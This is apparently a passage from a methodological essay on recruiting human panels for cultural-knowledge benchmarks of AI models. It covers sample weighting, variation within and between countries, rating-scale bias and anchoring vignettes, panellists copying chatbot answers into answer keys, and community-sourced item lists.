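Castorena and colleagues weighted their samples by sex, age, education and region. These are some of the results:

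| | Population | Online sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Chile | 52% | 62% | 50% |
| Living in Bogotá, Colombia | 17% | 8% | 19% |
| No schooling or primary only, Colombia | 43% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Secondary education, Mexico (2021) | 47% | 16% | 69% |
| Own their home, Brazil | 71% | 47% | 46% |

Weighting brought sex and region close to the census figures. It could do little to correct the share of the least educated Colombians because the sample contained hardly any. In Mexico, it pushed the share with secondary education well past the true figure, probably because those people stood in for the missing less educated people. Home ownership in Brazil, which was not used to calculate the weights, stayed as inaccurate as before. The weights don't include knowledge of a dish either, so weighting by age and region won't necessarily correct errors in it.

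Choosing participants more carefully helps a little. In three countries, the researchers tried sample matching, which means drawing random people from census records and inviting the panel members who most resemble them. In Brazil, this raised the share of participants with only primary education from 18 to 23 percent, still less than half the true figure. Commercial quotas have similar limits. *An examination of how six reasons for valuing nature are endorsed* used a survey of 1,000 people in each of 12 countries, with quotas for age, gender and region. In ten of the countries the interviews were online, but the paper treats the samples as representative of the wider population only in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

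*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how people from different language groups use AI answers. The researchers tried to balance participants' education levels but found too few Chinese participants on Prolific to do this at scale.

None of these methods can fix a panel of five. If four members live in cities and one in the countryside, weighting the panel to match a population that is 60 percent rural gives the rural member a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.5. The rural member can then outvote the other four combined. With a panel this small, it is better to publish where each member lives so readers can see who is missing.

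### How much do countries differ?

Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz reported in 2011 that personal values vary more within countries than between them. This weakens the case for recruiting by country to study values, because doing so makes most sense if people within a country resemble one another much more than they resemble foreigners.

Agarwal and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They took 500 survey respondents, 100 from each of five countries, and trained a simple statistical model to guess a person's country from their answers about values. The model was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. They conclude that respondents from different countries have distinct values.

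The two findings are compatible because small differences add up over many questions. Suppose two countries' average answers are half a standard deviation apart on every question. About 6 percent of the total variation is then between the countries, and the rest is within them. Someone who guesses a person's country from one answer will be right about 60 percent of the time. With answers to 40 unrelated questions, they will be right about 94 percent of the time. Real answers are related to one another, so it takes more questions to reach the same accuracy, but the statistical model had 111 pieces of information about each person.

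A country can therefore have a recognisable profile even though knowing a person's nationality is little help in predicting their answer to a single question. Tests of cultural knowledge usually score questions one at a time, so variation within countries matters a great deal. In the example above, researchers who compare the average answers of five people from each country will put the two countries in the wrong order about 21 percent of the time. They would need about 31 people from each to reduce that to 2.5 percent.

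Countries probably differ more sharply on matters such as school meals or public holidays, which often follow national rules, than they do on values. Myung and colleagues counted the words that different panels' answers to the same questions had in common. The overlap was greatest between Indonesia and West Java, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and between Spain and Mexico. The first result is reassuring because West Java is a province of Indonesia, but the other two suggest that a shared language or history can matter as much as a border.

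The lowest overlaps were between Northern Nigeria and Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. These are harder to interpret because shorter lists of answers are less likely to overlap, whatever the cultures have in common. The panels in Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Korea all gave fewer than three different answers per question on average, compared with more than four in the United States.

A country is still a practical unit for recruiting people, since censuses and online panels record it. Researchers can test whether it is also the right unit for scoring by recruiting from two regions of the same country and from a neighbouring country, then seeing which groups give the most similar answers. If the two regions differ as much as the two countries do, a single national answer key will hide much of the variation the study set out to measure.

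### When the same rating means different things

Even two perfectly representative panels may use a rating scale differently, partly because of translation. A Swedish phrase for "quite familiar" may suggest more knowledge than its closest equivalent in Thai. Researchers can have a second translator put the questionnaire back into the original language. This catches plain mistakes but is less likely to catch phrases that differ only in strength.

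People also differ in how readily they agree with a statement, whatever it says. One way to detect this is to include pairs of opposites. In the example below, the first panel seems to know the custom better if researchers ask only the positive question:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that most people here know the custom | 70% | 60% |
| Agree that few people here know the custom | 50% | 30% |
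| Average after reversing the second answer | 60% | 65% |

Panel A agreed more than panel B with both statements, although the statements contradict each other. Reversing the second answer leaves panel A at 50 percent and moves panel B from 30 percent to 70. Averaging the two answers then puts panel B ahead.

People also judge themselves against those around them, which is a less visible problem. A woman in a village where everyone makes a certain cheese may call herself "somewhat familiar" with cheesemaking because her neighbours know more. Someone in a city who has read one article about it may say the same. Comparing two countries' averages can then hide a real difference, because each panel judges itself by its own country's standard.

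One remedy is anchoring vignettes, which Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced in 2004. Respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate them on the same scale they use to rate themselves. In the best-known example, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared respondents' self-ratings with their ratings of the imaginary people.

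The method would work like this for familiarity with a dish. Everyone reads about Maria, who has heard the dish's name but never seen it, and Ana, who has often eaten it and can list the ingredients. They then rate Maria, Ana and themselves from 1 to 7:

| | Maria | Ana | Self | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in country A | 4 | 6 | 5 | Between Maria and Ana |
| Respondent in country B | 2 | 4 | 5 | Above Ana |

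Both people give themselves a 5, but the one in country B claims to know more than Ana. Two vignettes allow five possible positions: below Maria, level with Maria, between the two, level with Ana, and above Ana. Researchers compare these positions, not the raw ratings, across countries.

This assumes that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for Maria and Ana, and that they understand the two descriptions the same way in every country. The first assumption fails if respondents are modest about themselves but not about strangers. The second can fail through translation, or if "often eaten it" suggests once a week in one country and once a year in another. Some respondents also rate Maria above Ana, which leaves their own position unclear. And vignettes don't stop people from claiming to know things that don't exist, so a familiarity survey would still need foils.

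Each vignette also adds a question, so a separate pair for each of hundreds of dishes would make the survey too long. Researchers could use one pair for each topic, or ask what people have done instead of how familiar they feel. "Have you eaten this in the past year?" still needs translating, but it leaves less room for people to apply different standards.

### Answers written by AI

A panel can also go wrong if its members let an AI model answer for them. In surveys with 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that the share of answers written with AI help ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and making copying and pasting harder reduced AI use, but did not necessarily improve the answers.

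The trend seems general, though estimates of its size are uncertain. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a significantly higher share of AI-written answers in those of its seven surveys conducted after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the answers flagged in the older surveys must be false alarms, which makes those surveys a useful check on the detection method. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid people online for written answers said they had seen some that came from AI. Most of these 44 judged by writing style, which is subjective, and only five had used automated detectors.

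Writing style is even less useful for detecting AI use in a cultural test, because an answer can be a single word. A panellist asked for a popular Ethiopian dish could copy "injera" from a chatbot. Myung and colleagues told their panellists not to use AI services or search engines, but they could not tell from a one-word answer whether people had obeyed.

AI-written answers make the answer key circular because the test then compares a model with itself or a closely related model. The effect can be large even when few people cheat. Suppose each panellist has a 10 percent chance of using AI on a question. The chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Under BLEnD's rule, matching one panellist's answer is enough for full marks. A model that gives the same answers as the chatbot and would score 60 percent against a clean key would therefore score 0.60 + 0.40 ×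 0.41, or about 76 percent. It appears to know more about the country than it does because panellists have copied its mistakes into the key.

Requiring four matching votes makes the answer key harder to corrupt, since one copied answer can't enter it alone. Cultural consensus theory may be more vulnerable, because if several panellists consult the same chatbot, their answers will match unusually often, and the method will probably give them the highest competence scores and the most influence over the key.

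To detect answers written by AI, Xu and Malkin recommend recording how people type and including instructions or questions that only an AI model would respond to. Interviewing people face to face would be safer but costs more. A cheaper check for cultural tests is to compare each panellist's answers with those of popular chatbots, especially on questions that chatbots are known to get wrong. A resident may well name the same famous dish as a chatbot, but is unlikely to repeatedly make the same mistakes.

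### Asking communities for their own lists

Researchers can ask members of a community which cultural items a list should include, instead of recruiting a panel to answer fixed questions. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* while building SCALE, a collection of named cultural items from 29 countries. They also used two cheaper sources, the database Wikidata and the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the project shows what community contributions add.

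Wikidata and Gemini covered all 29 countries and seven topics. Limited resources restricted community sourcing to nine countries and three topics: cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals. For those countries, it produced about 200 items per topic that the other sources had missed. The researchers chose these topics because databases cover them poorly compared with landmarks and historical events, so community sourcing would probably add fewer items for other topics.

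Community sourcing needs people who can recruit locally, pay contributors under each country's rules and translate what they write. Translation takes judgement, because a literal version can ruin the item. Stepanyan and colleagues say, for example, that "kimono" should stay "kimono" in English and not become "dress". Their project used one main language per country, which leaves out many communities in places such as India and Nigeria. Contributors also choose to take part, and a local organiser's friends may be no more typical of a country than the members of an online panel.

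Gemini's suggestions raised a different problem. It proposed up to 300 items for each country and topic, and the researchers had people check only the 30 percent with the lowest web search popularity. Three local people looked at each of these, and a single "yes" was enough to keep an item. The researchers chose this lenient rule to protect regional customs that most of the country doesn't know. It also lets more mistakes through:

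| | Kept if one of three says yes | Kept if two of three say yes |
|---|---|---|
| A real item that 20% of people would recognise | 49% | 10% |
| A false item that 10% of people would approve | 27% | 3% |

A majority rule would remove nearly all the false items but also nine in ten of the regional ones. Adding items known to be false to the list would show how often the checkers approve them, and researchers could then ask for a second opinion where it matters. The researchers included the other 70 percent of Gemini's suggestions without this check and acknowledge that these may contain errors.

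Community sourcing finds things that an outside researcher, a database or an AI model would miss. BLEnD's shared questions turned up some local customs, such as Assamese families gathering for the festival of Bihu, but only when a question happened to cover them. However, a list of contributed items doesn't show how many people know each one, so researchers would still have to take the list to a panel to measure that.
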